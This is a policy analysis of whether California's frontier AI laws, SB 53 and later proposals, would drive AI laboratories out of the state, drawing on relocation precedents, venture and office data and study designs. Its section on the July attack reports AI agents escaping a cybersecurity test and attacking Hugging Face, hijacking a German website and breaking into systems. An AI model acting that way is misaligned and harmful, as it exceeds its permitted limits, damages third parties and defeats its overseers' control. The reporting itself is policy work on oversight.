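The dollar value of the lost 10% depends on how much the laboratory spends. Suppose it has 1,000 researchers who each cost an illustrative $1 million a year, and it spends $11.9 billion a year on computing for research and internal use, twice the minimum that Tom's Hardware estimated for Anthropic in the first half of 2026. The cluster may make only the researchers' own work more productive, or it may also lead them to better experiments, in which case leaving would waste computing power too.

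| Size of new cluster compared with San Francisco's | Output lost | Yearly loss, researchers' work only | Yearly loss, computing included |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-half | 4.5% | $45 million | $0.6 billion |
| One-fifth | 10% | $100 million | $1.3 billion |
| One-tenth | 14% | $140 million | $1.8 billion |

The right estimate is probably between the last two columns. Researchers decide which experiments to run, so better ideas reduce the number of chips needed, but a long training run uses about the same computing power in Austin as in San Francisco.

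Several of the assumptions are doubtful. Moretti's patents date from 1971 to 2007, before video calls and shared code made it easier to work at a distance, and AI laboratories keep many of their best ideas secret instead of patenting them. A laboratory that moved as a whole would bring 1,000 colleagues along and make the new cluster bigger. If its rivals moved to the same city, most of the loss could disappear. But the loss could also be larger than the table shows, because the table leaves out researchers who would quit rather than move, and because a company racing its competitors gets more value from research than it spends on it.

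The table also leaves out what the laboratory would save. Vranich and Ohanian report that 2019 prices were 10.4% above the national average in California and 0.5% below it in Texas. If pay fell in proportion to prices, the laboratory would save about $99 million a year on its researchers, almost exactly its loss in the middle row if only their own work suffered. Someone earning $1 million also owes roughly $100,000 a year in California income tax and would owe none in Texas. Top AI researchers can probably refuse a pay cut wherever they live, but a laboratory in Texas could pay them the same and leave them much better off.

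If the lower estimates of the cluster's value are right, Texas would look attractive even without a safety law. OpenAI and Anthropic have nonetheless kept their headquarters in San Francisco. Their founders may like the city or want to avoid the disruption of a move, but staying also makes sense if the cluster's value is closer to the higher estimates. The income tax alone would come to about $100 million a year for 1,000 such researchers, more than 350 times the $283,000 paperwork estimate. Companies that stay despite that tax are unlikely to leave because of the paperwork.

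A cap on automated research could outweigh the advantage of staying if it repeatedly delayed only Californian laboratories. A one-month delay could cost Anthropic up to $2 billion in a quarter, more than any yearly loss in the table. Moretti's figure is also least reliable for automated research, because he measured what human inventors gain from working near one another.

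## Cases in which companies left, threatened to leave or withheld products

Statistical studies estimate how the average company responds to a cost, but lawmakers usually hear from one company objecting to one rule. In a few such disputes, enough time has passed to compare what the companies said with what they did. None involved a frontier safety law, and even OpenAI's 2025 dispute with California was about charity law.

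### OpenAI's restructuring

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit and later added a for-profit arm to raise money. By 2025 it wanted to put a new for-profit company at its center, and a $19 billion funding deal depended on the change, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California, according to the Wall Street Journal*. A coalition of foundations, nonprofits and labor unions wanted Attorney General Rob Bonta to check the plan against state charity law. In September the Wall Street Journal reported that executives had discussed leaving California if the state obstructed them. According to SFist's (2025) summary, the Journal cited unnamed people close to the company, and the move was a "last-ditch" option.

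OpenAI answered that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). The report and the denial can both be true, because executives can discuss a move without planning one.

Moving would have done little to help OpenAI avoid state review of its plan. California's attorney general supervises charities that do business or hold assets in the state, including those incorporated elsewhere, according to the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with the company. Moving to Texas would therefore not have ended Bonta's interest in the assets OpenAI had built up in San Francisco. Delaware's attorney general was also reviewing the plan because the nonprofit is a Delaware corporation, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*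 (2025), and that review would have continued wherever OpenAI put its offices.

The dispute ended on October 28, 2025. In *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI's Recapitalization Plan* (2025), California Attorney General Bonta said he had won concessions on safety and charitable assets, and "a commitment that OpenAI will remain right here in California". He told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court.

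The signed terms are looser than Bonta's phrase. The nonprofit and the new company must keep their headquarters in California, subject to their directors' fiduciary duties (the directors' legal obligations to the organizations they run). The nonprofit must also give the attorney general 21 days' notice before it agrees to move either headquarters. Read literally, the terms would let the directors approve a move after three weeks if they decided their duties required it. The memorandum mentions plans to hire more people in California but sets no number, so it mainly protects the headquarters.

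It is hard to tell how much the talk of leaving helped OpenAI. Asianet Newsable, relaying a later Journal story, reports that the company spent months presenting itself as the economic heart of California and that Bonta was prepared to sue. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then told Bonta that he would not leave or sue the state if Bonta blocked the plan. Altman wrote on X after the settlement that he had promised not to threaten to leave the way other companies do. A promise to stay may have made a deal easier. But Bonta also knew what the state stood to lose, since the memorandum credits OpenAI with thousands of jobs and more than $1 billion a year in benefits to California.

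Critics thought OpenAI had got its way. Orson Aguilar, who runs the nonprofit LatinoProsperity, said the deal showed a corporation's tremendous influence, according to CalMatters' *OpenAI just cut a deal with California*. Others objected that the same people could sit on the boards of both the nonprofit and the company it is supposed to control. In May 2026 the coalition asked Bonta to reconsider, citing new evidence from a trial between Elon Musk and Altman, according to the Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026).

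OpenAI's spending is better evidence of its intentions than the leak or the denial. In February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect, it signed a ten-year lease on a Mountain View campus with room for up to 2,200 workers, according to News Anyway's *OpenAI's Next Move, A Secretive Silicon Valley Campus Dedicated Exclusively to AGI* (2026). Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026) reported that the company made that request in August, though it had once opposed the law. The settlement did not cover other litigation, and a year later Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face.

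### Threats as a bargaining tool

A threat to leave can work even when lawmakers think it is probably a bluff. Suppose a lawmaker believes that a company will leave with probability q, that its departure would cost the state V a year, and that the rule in dispute is worth B a year to the public. Dropping the rule looks better whenever

q × V > B

Suppose the company brings in $200 million a year and the rule is worth $10 million. By this calculation, a lawmaker should give way if the chance that the company will leave is above 5%, so even one who is 90% sure that it will stay should give way. The calculation leaves out that giving way also teaches other companies to make the same threat.

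California is unusually exposed to such threats because a few people pay so much of its tax. The top 1% of earners pay nearly half of its personal income tax, according to the Associated Press' *Proposed billionaires' tax in California rattles Silicon Valley, entangles Gov. Newsom* (2026). Walters (2026) points out in *Artificial intelligence fears and profits play yin-and-yang roles in California politics* that the politicians trying to get tougher on AI also need money from AI stock for the state budget.

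The proposed one-time tax on billionaires' wealth, which the Associated Press covered, set off the loudest recent round of threats to leave. Aaron Levie, who runs the software company Box and is not a billionaire, warned that the tax would push entrepreneurs to start companies elsewhere. Newsom also opposed it, and some analysts expected an exodus to cost California hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue.

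Before the November 2026 vote on California's proposed billionaire tax, Meta disclosed that its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, was considering moving his home out of the state, according to CBS News' *Mark Zuckerberg threatened to leave California over proposed billionaire tax, Meta says*. He would have owed about $12.4 billion. Meta's board approved a new class of nonvoting stock that he could sell to pay the tax without giving up any control of the company. In return, he promised to stay in California for eight years unless Meta moved its headquarters.

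Meta disclosed this in a regulatory filing, so it deserves more weight than a remark on social media, as Anthropic's prospectus does. But moving in late 2026 would not have exempted Zuckerberg from the tax, because the tax's residency date, January 1, had already passed. He might still have wanted to avoid later taxes. The concession came from Meta's shareholders, who had reason to fear losing him whether or not the move would save him money.

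Companies sometimes carry out their threats to leave. In May 2020 Elon Musk, angry that Alameda County would not let Tesla's Fremont factory reopen during the pandemic, said he would move the company's headquarters to Texas or Nevada. Tesla moved its headquarters to Austin in 2021, but the county's order had already ended, so the move did not free the company from the rule Musk had objected to. The factory stayed in Fremont, and in 2023 Tesla opened an engineering headquarters in Palo Alto. California lost the corporate headquarters and some senior jobs but kept most of the work Tesla did there.

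### Uber's self-driving cars

Uber put self-driving Volvos on the streets of San Francisco, its home city, on December 14, 2016, without the permit that California requires for testing. The permit cost $150, according to Consumer Watchdog's *Uber Halts San Francisco Driverless Cars As DMV Revokes Test Fleet Registration*, and holders had to share crash data and other information with the state. Uber argued that the law did not cover its cars because a person sat ready to take over, which meant they were not autonomous. About 20 other companies, including Google, Tesla and Mercedes-Benz, already held permits, the Los Angeles Times (2016) reported.

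A week later the Department of Motor Vehicles revoked the registrations of 16 Uber cars because the company had not marked them as test vehicles (Schneider, 2016, *Uber Stops Self-Driving Test In California After DMV Pulls Registrations*). The department offered to help Uber get a permit and said it could issue one in less than 72 hours. *Uber's self-driving cars get kicked out of SF, seek refuge in Arizona* (The Register, 2016) reported that Uber instead sent the cars to Arizona by truck the next morning, just after saying it was "100 per cent committed to California". Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, welcomed them.

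The $150 fee was too small to explain the move, but Uber may have disliked sharing its test data, or feared that accepting the permit would let regulators decide what counted as a self-driving car. Moving was also easy because the rule applied to tests on California's roads, so Uber could truck the cars to another state in a day and keep its headquarters in San Francisco. Consumerist soon reported that Uber might be ready to try California again, and in March 2017 Uber obtained the permit it had refused.

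Uber also kept testing in Arizona. On the night of March 18, 2018, one of its modified Volvos struck and killed a woman walking across a road in Tempe. The automated system was controlling the car, with an operator in the driver's seat, according to the National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. Investigators concluded that the operator had been looking at her phone, and that Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's insufficient oversight had contributed to the crash. Two months after the crash, Uber closed its Arizona operation and planned limited testing in Pittsburgh and two California cities, according to METRO Magazine.

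Uber's crash in Arizona shows that a lenient state can't protect a company from the consequences of an accident. Uber sold its self-driving unit in 2020. One crash isn't enough to show that Arizona's lighter rules made testing more dangerous, because the same car might have hit someone in San Francisco.

The other developers kept testing in California under the rule that Uber had rejected. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, tested in both states. It opened its first commercial service near Phoenix in 2018 and began carrying paying passengers in San Francisco several years later. Arizona may have gotten the earlier launch because of its lighter rules, which opponents of regulation can cite in their favor, but California's permit requirement did not keep the industry out of the state.

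### New York's license for virtual-currency firms

New York had a clearer exodus in 2015, when its Department of Financial Services began requiring a license, known as the BitLicense, for companies that held or exchanged virtual currency, such as bitcoin, for customers. The rule covered any firm that served New Yorkers, wherever it had its offices. Licensed firms had to hold as much capital as the department required, keep detailed records, check customers' identities and get written approval before introducing a new product or substantially changing an existing one.

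The application fee was $5,000, but Bitstamp, an exchange that applied, put its total cost at about $100,000, including legal fees and staff time. If an exchange earned $10 a year from each customer, it would need 10,000 customers in New York to recover that in a year. Many exchanges were tiny then, and New York had only about 6% of the country's people.

At least ten companies stopped serving the state that summer, including the exchanges Kraken, Bitfinex and Poloniex. Kraken, which had its headquarters in San Francisco, said that the license cost more than its business in New York was worth. About 20 companies applied for licenses instead. The department issued them slowly. Circle received one in September 2015, Ripple in 2016 and Coinbase in January 2017, and the department had granted only about nine by the middle of 2018.

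Few companies came back. Kraken was still refusing New Yorkers about ten years later. Bitfinex said it had left, but the state's attorney general found that it had kept serving some New Yorkers, and in 2021 Bitfinex and its affiliate Tether agreed to an $18.5 million settlement. In 2020 the department created a conditional license, which let a new company operate through one that already had a full license. PayPal entered the market that way.

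The BitLicense is the strongest example for people who worry about startups. Its cost hardly varied with a firm's size, which drove small firms out of the New York market and left it to firms that could afford lawyers. SB 53 avoids most of that problem with a $500 million revenue test, which the BitLicense lacked. If California's new bills extended expensive licensing or testing duties to every developer, New York's experience would be a reasonable guide to how small developers would respond.

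New York's BitLicense is weaker evidence for relocation. It applied to any firm serving New Yorkers, so an exchange in Manhattan could not avoid it by moving to New Jersey if it kept its New York customers. Firms that wanted to avoid it stopped serving New Yorkers instead, which left residents with fewer exchanges to choose from. The city kept most of the jobs and a sizable virtual-currency industry, including Gemini and Paxos, which operated under state trust charters, and the data company Chainalysis, whose software business did not need a license.

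### AI products withheld in Europe

Companies have withdrawn or withheld products from the European Union, much as Kraken did in New York, but most came back within months. The EU has about 450 million people, so a company gives up far more by staying out of it than by staying out of New York.

| Product | Release elsewhere | Release in the EU | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's chatbot Bard | May 2023, in 180 countries and territories | July 2023 | 2 months |
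| Anthropic's chatbot Claude | July 2023, in the US and Britain | May 2024 | 10 months |
| Apple Intelligence on iPhones | October 2024 | End of March 2025 | 5 months |
| OpenAI's video generator Sora | December 2024 | February 2025 | Under 3 months |
| Meta's Llama 3.2 vision models | September 2024 | Not licensed to EU developers | Indefinite |

Regulation clearly caused some of these delays. Ireland's data protection authority, which oversees Google's handling of Europeans' data, said in 2023 that the company had not given it enough information about Bard's effect on privacy. Apple blamed its delay on the Digital Markets Act, a competition law that can require large technology companies to open their systems to rivals. Meta complained that regulation was unpredictable after privacy regulators challenged its plan to train models on Europeans' public posts.

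The causes of the other delays are less certain. Sora also arrived late in Britain, which has neither the Digital Markets Act nor the EU's AI Act. OpenAI may have been short of computing power or worried about privacy law, which is nearly the same in Britain and the EU. But Claude reached Britain ten months before the EU, so the wording of privacy law can't explain why it came to the EU later.

None of the companies clearly blamed its delay on a safety rule for frontier models. The AI Act's duties on general-purpose models took effect only in August 2025, after every release in the table. So the delays show how companies respond to privacy and competition laws that regulate what a product does with data or with rivals' services. A duty to publish a safety plan would give a company less reason to wait, because it doesn't require changing the product.

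Meta's decision matters most for startups. The license for its vision models excluded companies whose main place of business was in the EU, but it let Europeans use products that others had built with the models. A startup in Berlin could not build on the models, but an American competitor could, and could sell the product to Berliners. Opponents of frontier rules fear this kind of indirect harm to startups. European startups could still use other open models, so Meta's restriction put them at a disadvantage only if those models were worse.

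### Gene-splicing in Cambridge

The most encouraging precedent for supporters of regulation comes from Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT. In the 1970s biologists learned to insert DNA from one organism into another. Nobody knew whether bacteria altered this way could spread disease, and in 1976 the National Institutes of Health, the main federal funder of medical research, issued safety guidelines for the laboratories it funded.

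That summer Harvard planned a laboratory for experiments that needed fairly strict containment. Mayor Alfred Vellucci held public hearings, and the city council called for a moratorium on such experiments, which it later extended. Some scientists warned that political control of research would drive their colleagues away. A panel of residents studied the matter for several months and recommended that the work go ahead with extra precautions. In February 1977 the council passed an ordinance, the first of its kind in an American city. It made the federal guidelines binding, added monitoring and a local biohazards committee, and banned experiments in the most dangerous category.

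The warnings had some basis. Tom Maniatis, who was developing ways to copy and store genes, took his work out of Cambridge during the dispute and joined the California Institute of Technology in 1977. But he had returned to Harvard by the early 1980s. By then the city had extended its rules to companies, and the biotechnology firm Biogen had chosen to open laboratories in Cambridge. Over the next three decades the city became one of the world's largest biotechnology centers.

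The ordinance cost little to follow. Scientists elsewhere who took federal money had to obey the same guidelines, so a laboratory that left Cambridge would have escaped only the city's additions and still paid most of the cost. It would also have been farther from two great universities and several teaching hospitals. Companies in Cambridge could plan ahead because they knew the rules, whereas a neighboring town without any might have declared a moratorium of its own once a laboratory arrived.

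That last advantage is easy to exaggerate. Berkeley and Princeton adopted similar rules in the same period, and Princeton did not develop a comparable cluster. Universities, federal research money and empty industrial land near MIT explain much more of Cambridge's success than the rule does. The case shows that a cluster can grow under a modest local safety rule, but not that the rule helped.

Unlike the ordinance, the moratorium stopped some experiments altogether. A scientist racing to clone a gene could lose the race in seven months. The ordinance resembles SB 53, while the moratorium is closer to a cap on automated research at frontier AI companies. Cambridge's success is weak evidence of how laboratories would respond to a long cap, because the council lifted its moratorium before most researchers had to decide whether to leave.

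### Which companies left

These cases are not a random sample. Reporters cover threats and departures but rarely write about a company that pays a $150 fee and keeps working. Cambridge, by contrast, is famous because the scientists' warnings look foolish beside the industry that came later. A better measure is the share of regulated companies that left. In California, Uber was the one that left out of about 21 developers, or about 5%. In New York, about ten companies left and 20 applied, so roughly a third of the companies on record left. Neither share counts people who never started a company because of the rules.

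| Case | What brought a company under the rule | What left | What stayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | Charitable assets and business in California | Nothing | Headquarters and staff |
| Uber, 2016 | Testing on California's roads | 16 cars, for about three months | Headquarters |
| Virtual currency, 2015 | Customers in New York | Service to New Yorkers | Much of the city's industry |
| AI products, 2023–2025 | Mostly users in the EU | Products, usually for months | The companies' European business |
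| Cambridge, 1977 | Laboratory work in the city | A few researchers | Universities, and later an industry |

The exchanges that left New York faced a small market, where the license could cost an exchange more than its customers there were worth. When Uber left, the rule it faced applied only in one place and its equipment was easy to move. Companies mostly stayed, or came back, when the market was large, when the rule would still have applied to them after they left, or when the place had people they could not easily replace.

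SB 53 has little in common with the cases in which companies left, because a large company that moved to Texas would still bear much of the law's burden. A cap on automated research that covered only computers in California would be more like Uber's case, because a company could move the work without moving its engineers. To escape a cap on research directed from California, a company might have to move most of its staff, and none of these cases shows a large employer doing that to escape a single rule.

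## San Francisco's AI industry since the first laws passed

Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and its main duties took effect on January 1, 2026. Eleven months later, AI companies in San Francisco have more money and office space than before the law, and no frontier developer appears to have given SB 53 as a reason for leaving California. That counts against the most extreme predictions of 2024. But SB 53 is much milder than the bill those predictions were about, and it took effect during a boom large enough to hide a modest loss.

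### Venture funding

San Francisco companies raised about $281.5 billion of venture capital in the first nine months of 2026, nearly all of it for AI, according to PwC's *Markets to Watch* (2026). AI companies across the whole Bay Area raised about $126 billion in all of 2025. PwC estimates that the city received about 54% of the world's AI venture money in 2026. The Bay Area received roughly 60% in 2025, but it is larger than the city, so the two shares don't show a decline.

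Four companies received 86% of the 2026 money, which left about $39 billion for the rest. If SB 53 had cut the other companies' funding by a tenth, the city's total would have been only about 1.5% lower. The largest laboratories also spend much of their money on computing in other states, so the total overstates what San Francisco gains.

Deal counts are a better guide to startups. PitchBook's *AI, Megadeals, and the Making of a Concentrated Venture Market* (2025) reports that the Bay Area had 22% of American venture deals in the first three quarters of 2025, its second-highest share in a decade. That period ended the day after Newsom signed the law, so the figure is a convenient baseline. A fall well below 22% would be a warning sign, though it wouldn't show that the law was the cause.

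*The AI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the bank MUFG, reported in February that more than 70% of North American AI venture money went to the Bay Area, but that AI startups were already gradually spreading across the country. Its venture data end in October 2025, before SB 53 took effect.

### Offices and jobs

A lease is better evidence of a company's intentions than a letter to a lawmaker, because a company that leaves partway through a ten-year lease must keep paying rent or find someone to take over the space. GlobeSt (2025) and The Real Deal's *AI companies driving stellar office leasing in SF* (2025) reported the property firm CBRE's figures on the city's offices from around the time Newsom signed the law, and CBRE's *San Francisco Office Figures Q2 2026* (2026) gives later ones.

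| CBRE's measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Vacant office space | 34.6% (third quarter of 2025) | 29.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Space that tenants were seeking | 7.9 million sq ft (third quarter of 2025) | 8.9 million sq ft (second quarter of 2026) |
| Space leased in the first half of the year | About 5.9 million sq ft (2025) | 7.3 million sq ft (2026) |

The recovery began before the law. Office vacancy peaked at 36.9% in the third quarter of 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047 and Newsom vetoed it. Other firms measure vacancy differently but also report a decline. Kidder Mathews (2026) puts it at 26.0% in the third quarter of 2026, down from 32% in 2024.

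Occupied space in San Francisco grew by about 964,000 square feet in the second quarter of 2026. CBRE attributes the growth to expanding AI companies, but the same report lists a new lease of 502,000 square feet by the city government, which accounts for roughly half of the growth.

The amount of office space AI companies hold is a more direct measure. The City of San Francisco put it at 3.4 million square feet in 2023, and GlobeSt reported 7 million at the end of 2025. CRE Daily's *AI Now Occupies 10% of San Francisco's Office Market* (August 2026) gave only a percentage. If that means 10% of all the city's office space, vacant or not, it comes to about 9 million square feet. If it means 10% of occupied space, AI companies would hold less space than they did at the end of 2025, which is unlikely given their leasing.

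On the first reading, the space grew by about 40% a year before SB 53 took effect and about 45% a year afterward. But the 10% figure is rounded, and rounding alone could put the later rate anywhere from 35% to 57%. These figures are therefore too imprecise to show whether the law slowed growth by five percentage points a year.

San Francisco depends heavily on two companies, Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic had 160 people in a 17,000-square-foot building in 2023, according to *San Francisco's AI Rebound Is Real, and So Is the Concentration Risk* (Kaufman, 2026). It now has nearly 1 million square feet in the Financial District, including a building on a 13-year lease that it will move into in 2027. OpenAI has also leased about 1 million square feet in the past two years, according to Fortune (2026). If both companies left, the city's vacancy rate would rise by about two percentage points,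 erasing some 40% of the past year's improvement.

Smaller companies have settled in several neighborhoods. CBRE reports that venture capital firms and small AI startups favor Jackson Square, and that robotics startups have filled space in Potrero Hill. AI companies of all sizes have moved into offices in the South Financial District that older technology companies gave up between 2020 and 2023. Cresa's *Q2 2026 San Francisco Office Occupiers Guide* (2026) lists a deal for 148,000 square feet in Showplace Square signed by Together.ai, which provides computing to AI developers. Kidder Mathews found that nearly 60% of the city's new office leases in 2026 were for less than 5,000 square feet, so small firms are still arriving, although not all of them work on AI.

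Employment is harder to measure because official statistics have no industry category for AI. In 2023 the city government said that San Francisco companies had posted 22% of the country's AI job openings, but there is no recent comparable figure. Kaufman, citing Anthropic's filings, reports that the company's staff grew from 940 at the end of 2024 to about 5,300 in late September 2026, a total that includes employees outside California.

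The industry's office space gives a rough estimate of its employment. At 200 square feet per person, 9 million square feet would hold 45,000 people, about 4% of the metropolitan area's 1.1 million jobs (Cushman & Wakefield, *San Francisco Office Q2 2026*, 2026). The true number is probably lower, because growing companies lease space before they hire.

### Growth outside the city

San Francisco's AI companies are also expanding outside the city, often nearby. Neely (2026), in *This time, San Francisco's office boom is flowing south*, describes OpenAI and the data company Databricks leasing offices in Silicon Valley. In earlier booms, companies such as Google started in the valley and expanded north. A company that moves between San Francisco and Silicon Valley stays under the same state law.

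Anthropic leased space in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in the third quarter of 2026, according to Banker & Tradesman's *Cambridge Plays Catch-up in AI Office Space Race*. CBRE found that Manhattan's share of the country's 100 largest office leases rose three percentage points in 2025, while the Bay Area's rose two. New York has since passed its own frontier AI law, so companies would gain little by moving to Manhattan to avoid SB 53.

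Texas is a more plausible destination because it has no frontier AI law. Technology companies added the most office space in San Francisco and Austin in the third quarter of 2026, according to UA.News' *US demand for offices rises amid shortage of new space*, citing CNBC. If companies were leaving California for Texas, Austin should have grown at San Francisco's expense, but both grew.

Elon Musk's xAI, a frontier developer, became part of Texas-based SpaceX in February 2026. Musk had announced SpaceX's move to Texas in July 2024, before California had a frontier AI law. He blamed a California law that stops schools from requiring staff to tell parents about a child's gender identity.

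New AI startups in Florida or Ohio were not necessarily driven out of California either, since generative AI seems to have made it easier to start a company anywhere. *AI and the Two Margins of Work*, a 2026 review, cites a study by Bena, Bian and Giannetti that found about 20% more startup formation in industries more exposed to generative AI, including outside the usual venture capital hubs. The review also describes a jump in applications to start AI businesses in 2023, two years before SB 53.

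San Francisco's success also gives people reasons to leave. Kaufman reports that the city's median house price rose 29% in a year, and PwC puts the rise in apartment rents at 15.6%. A founder who moves to Austin in 2026 could be leaving because of rent rather than regulation.

### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic priced its shares on November 18, 2026, the day California published its proposals for shutdown orders and a cap on automated research. The price was $83, above the expected range of $70 to $78, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic began trading after biggest IPO*. The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026) reports that the sale raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock market debut, and that the shares closed 17.1% higher on their first day.

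The sale shows that investors were willing to pay a high price for a San Francisco laboratory despite the prospect of stricter rules. According to Hürriyet, some investors did fear a regulatory crackdown, but they expected it to come from Congress. The price can't show how much the Californian proposals mattered, because the shares had no earlier market price for comparison. Investors' estimates of the laboratory's value had also swung widely for other reasons. According to The Paypers, they fell from as much as $2 trillion in early October to between $1.1 trillion and $1.3 trillion in November, after a drop in technology shares.

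The offering will make later departures harder to interpret. The Paypers expects it to create thousands of paper millionaires among Anthropic's current and former employees. California taxes capital gains at up to 13.3% and Texas doesn't tax them, which gives some shareholders a reason to move before they sell. If Anthropic's researchers move to Austin in 2027, tax will be at least as likely an explanation as AI regulation.

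### The tax on billionaires

In November 2026, California voters rejected the proposed wealth tax, Proposition 40, by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California voters reject Prop. 40 billionaire tax* (2026). According to WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback*, they narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets and can be undone only by another ballot measure.

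The proposal had already led some billionaires to leave California. Google co-founder Sergey Brin moved his residence to Nevada in late 2025, before the tax's cut-off date, according to Ynet's *The 'Avengers' won*. A Stanford study cited by CBS News found that departing billionaires, including Brin, Larry Page and Peter Thiel, had put about $540 billion, or 30% of the state's billionaire wealth, beyond the tax's reach. Daron Acemoglu and Joseph Stiglitz, Nobel Prize-winning economists who supported the tax, replied that California had attracted more venture funding since the proposal appeared.

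Neither side's evidence settles whether the tax hurt the AI industry. Brin can live in Nevada while Google's engineers stay in California. Venture funding grew, but that is weak evidence that either the tax or SB 53 was harmless, because four companies received most of the money during a worldwide boom.

Dolan and Iyer reported for CNN in *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires* that technology leaders had threatened to move their homes and even their businesses over the tax. Now that voters have rejected it, departures over the tax should become rarer, while departures over AI rules should become more common if the November proposals advance. That difference offers a way to tell the two apart.

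### The data-center moratorium

San Francisco's supervisors voted on October 6, 2026, to stop approving new data centers for 45 days. The mayor signed the measure ten days later, according to The Legal 500's *Pause Or Playbook?* (2026). It applies to data centers of any size but exempts repairs and computer rooms that are secondary to a building's main use. On November 17 the supervisors extended it to one year, World Journal's *金山新建資料中心禁令延長至1年 對AI產業嚴厲打擊* reports. Their reasons concerned electricity, water and pollution, not the risks that SB 53 addresses.

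The moratorium affected two known projects. iXBT describes a site in the Bayview district that wanted to expand from 9 to 36 megawatts, and a 49.5-megawatt project in Dogpatch that was still under discussion. World Journal calls the extension a severe blow to the AI industry, but also reports that no applications were pending. Laboratories already train their largest models elsewhere, so the moratorium is most likely to hurt companies that want a small testing facility near their engineers.

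Investment lost to data-center rules is also easy to mistake for investment lost to AI safety rules. A company can avoid San Francisco's data-center moratorium by building in another city. But Oakland has also paused approvals, until October 2027, and San Jose's mayor proposed a pause in November, according to KALW's *Bay Area cities extend or pass new moratoriums on data centers* (2026).

### The July attack and the weakness of the test

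SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report that its agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency office, told lawmakers on August 10 that the attack "did not meet the threshold", Pho reported in Mission Local.

The law's definitions explain why. According to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), the loss of control over a model or the theft of its weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. Other harm counts only if it comes from a catastrophic risk. Nobody appears to have been hurt in the attack. The law also covers some dangerously deceptive behavior by models, but only outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test.

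SB 53 also did not cover a May incident in which OpenAI's agents hijacked a German website, or break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models. The public learned about the July attack because OpenAI disclosed it and let in outside investigators. OpenAI let them examine only 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess how well the company's safeguards had worked.

SB 53 therefore created very little reporting work, even in the industry's most alarming year. Assemblymember Bauer-Kahan said at the August hearing that it was "unclear" whether any company was complying with the law. If some are not, their experience reveals even less about the cost of regulation. Supporters of light rules agree that SB 53 requires little. *California's AI law works by staying narrow*, from the free-market Reason Foundation, praises the law for leaving companies room to experiment. It notes that, starting in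 2027, the emergency office will publish anonymized summaries of incident reports, which should at least show how many companies file.

A short calculation shows how little the absence of flight reveals about stronger rules. Suppose someone believes there is a 30% chance that a law like the November proposals would drive a major laboratory out of California. Even if that is true, a laboratory would hardly leave over SB 53, so the chance of seeing no departure by now might be 95%. If it is false, the chance might be 99%. By Bayes' rule, the belief after a year without departures should be

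0.30 × 0.95 ÷ (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.99) ≈ 29%

SB 53's quiet first year barely changes the evidence on other AI safety laws, but it is much stronger evidence about SB 53 itself. Someone who had given SB 53 a 30% chance of driving out a major laboratory within a year or so, and thought a quiet first year would be only 20% likely in that case, should now lower that 30% to about 8%.

### A better comparison

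A better test would apply difference-in-differences, the method of the GDPR studies, to states with and without a frontier law. *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns* (2026) uses a method of this kind to study whether state laws reduced campaigns' use of AI-generated material. Adapted to startups, the method would fit the equation

Y = a + g + b × D

for each state and each quarter. Y is the number of new AI companies, on a logarithmic scale. The term a captures lasting differences between states, such as California's size, and g captures anything that affects every state at once, such as a recession. D is 1 if the state has a frontier law in force and 0 otherwise, so b estimates the law's effect.

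This simple version would give a misleading result because the AI boom favored San Francisco. In the first half of 2026, venture funding in the Seattle area fell about 40% from a year earlier, and the number of deals fell from 210 to 163, according to GeekWire (2026). Washington State has no frontier AI law, so the equation would count California's better results as an effect of SB 53. It is implausible that a duty to publish safety plans attracted hundreds of billions of dollars.

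A triple-difference design would remove part of the problem by also comparing startups that train very large models, which SB 53 covers, with startups that build applications on them. The growth rates in this example are invented:

| | Startups training very large models | Startups building applications | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | 30% | 50% | −20 points |
| States without a frontier law | 45% | 55% | −10 points |

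California's boom raises growth for both kinds of startup, so it mostly cancels out in the last column. The law's estimated effect is the gap between the two differences, which is 10 percentage points less growth for the covered startups.

Even this design has weaknesses. Very few startups train models above the computing threshold, and SB 53 may also bind such startups in other states if they sell to Californians. States without frontier laws may have other AI laws that affect startups. *Regulating AI* (2026) counts one state AI law in 2016 and more than 131 by 2024. With only one frontier law in force, the usual measures of statistical uncertainty are unreliable. Researchers could instead treat each of the 47 states without a frontier law as if it had passed one, and check how often a gap as large as California's appears. At best, California's gap would be the largest of the 48, which would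 happen by chance about 2% of the time.

The baseline should also start before August 2024, when the legislature passed SB 1047, because founders may have reacted to the prospect of regulation. A study that started in 2025 could miss companies that had already chosen another state.

There are too few large laboratories for statistical analysis, so researchers would have to follow each one. The most useful figure would be the monthly share of each laboratory's research job openings that are in California. If the November proposals become law, a laboratory that planned to leave would probably start hiring researchers elsewhere long before it moved its headquarters. Its sales and legal openings would make a good comparison, because a cap on automated research gives a company little reason to move those jobs.
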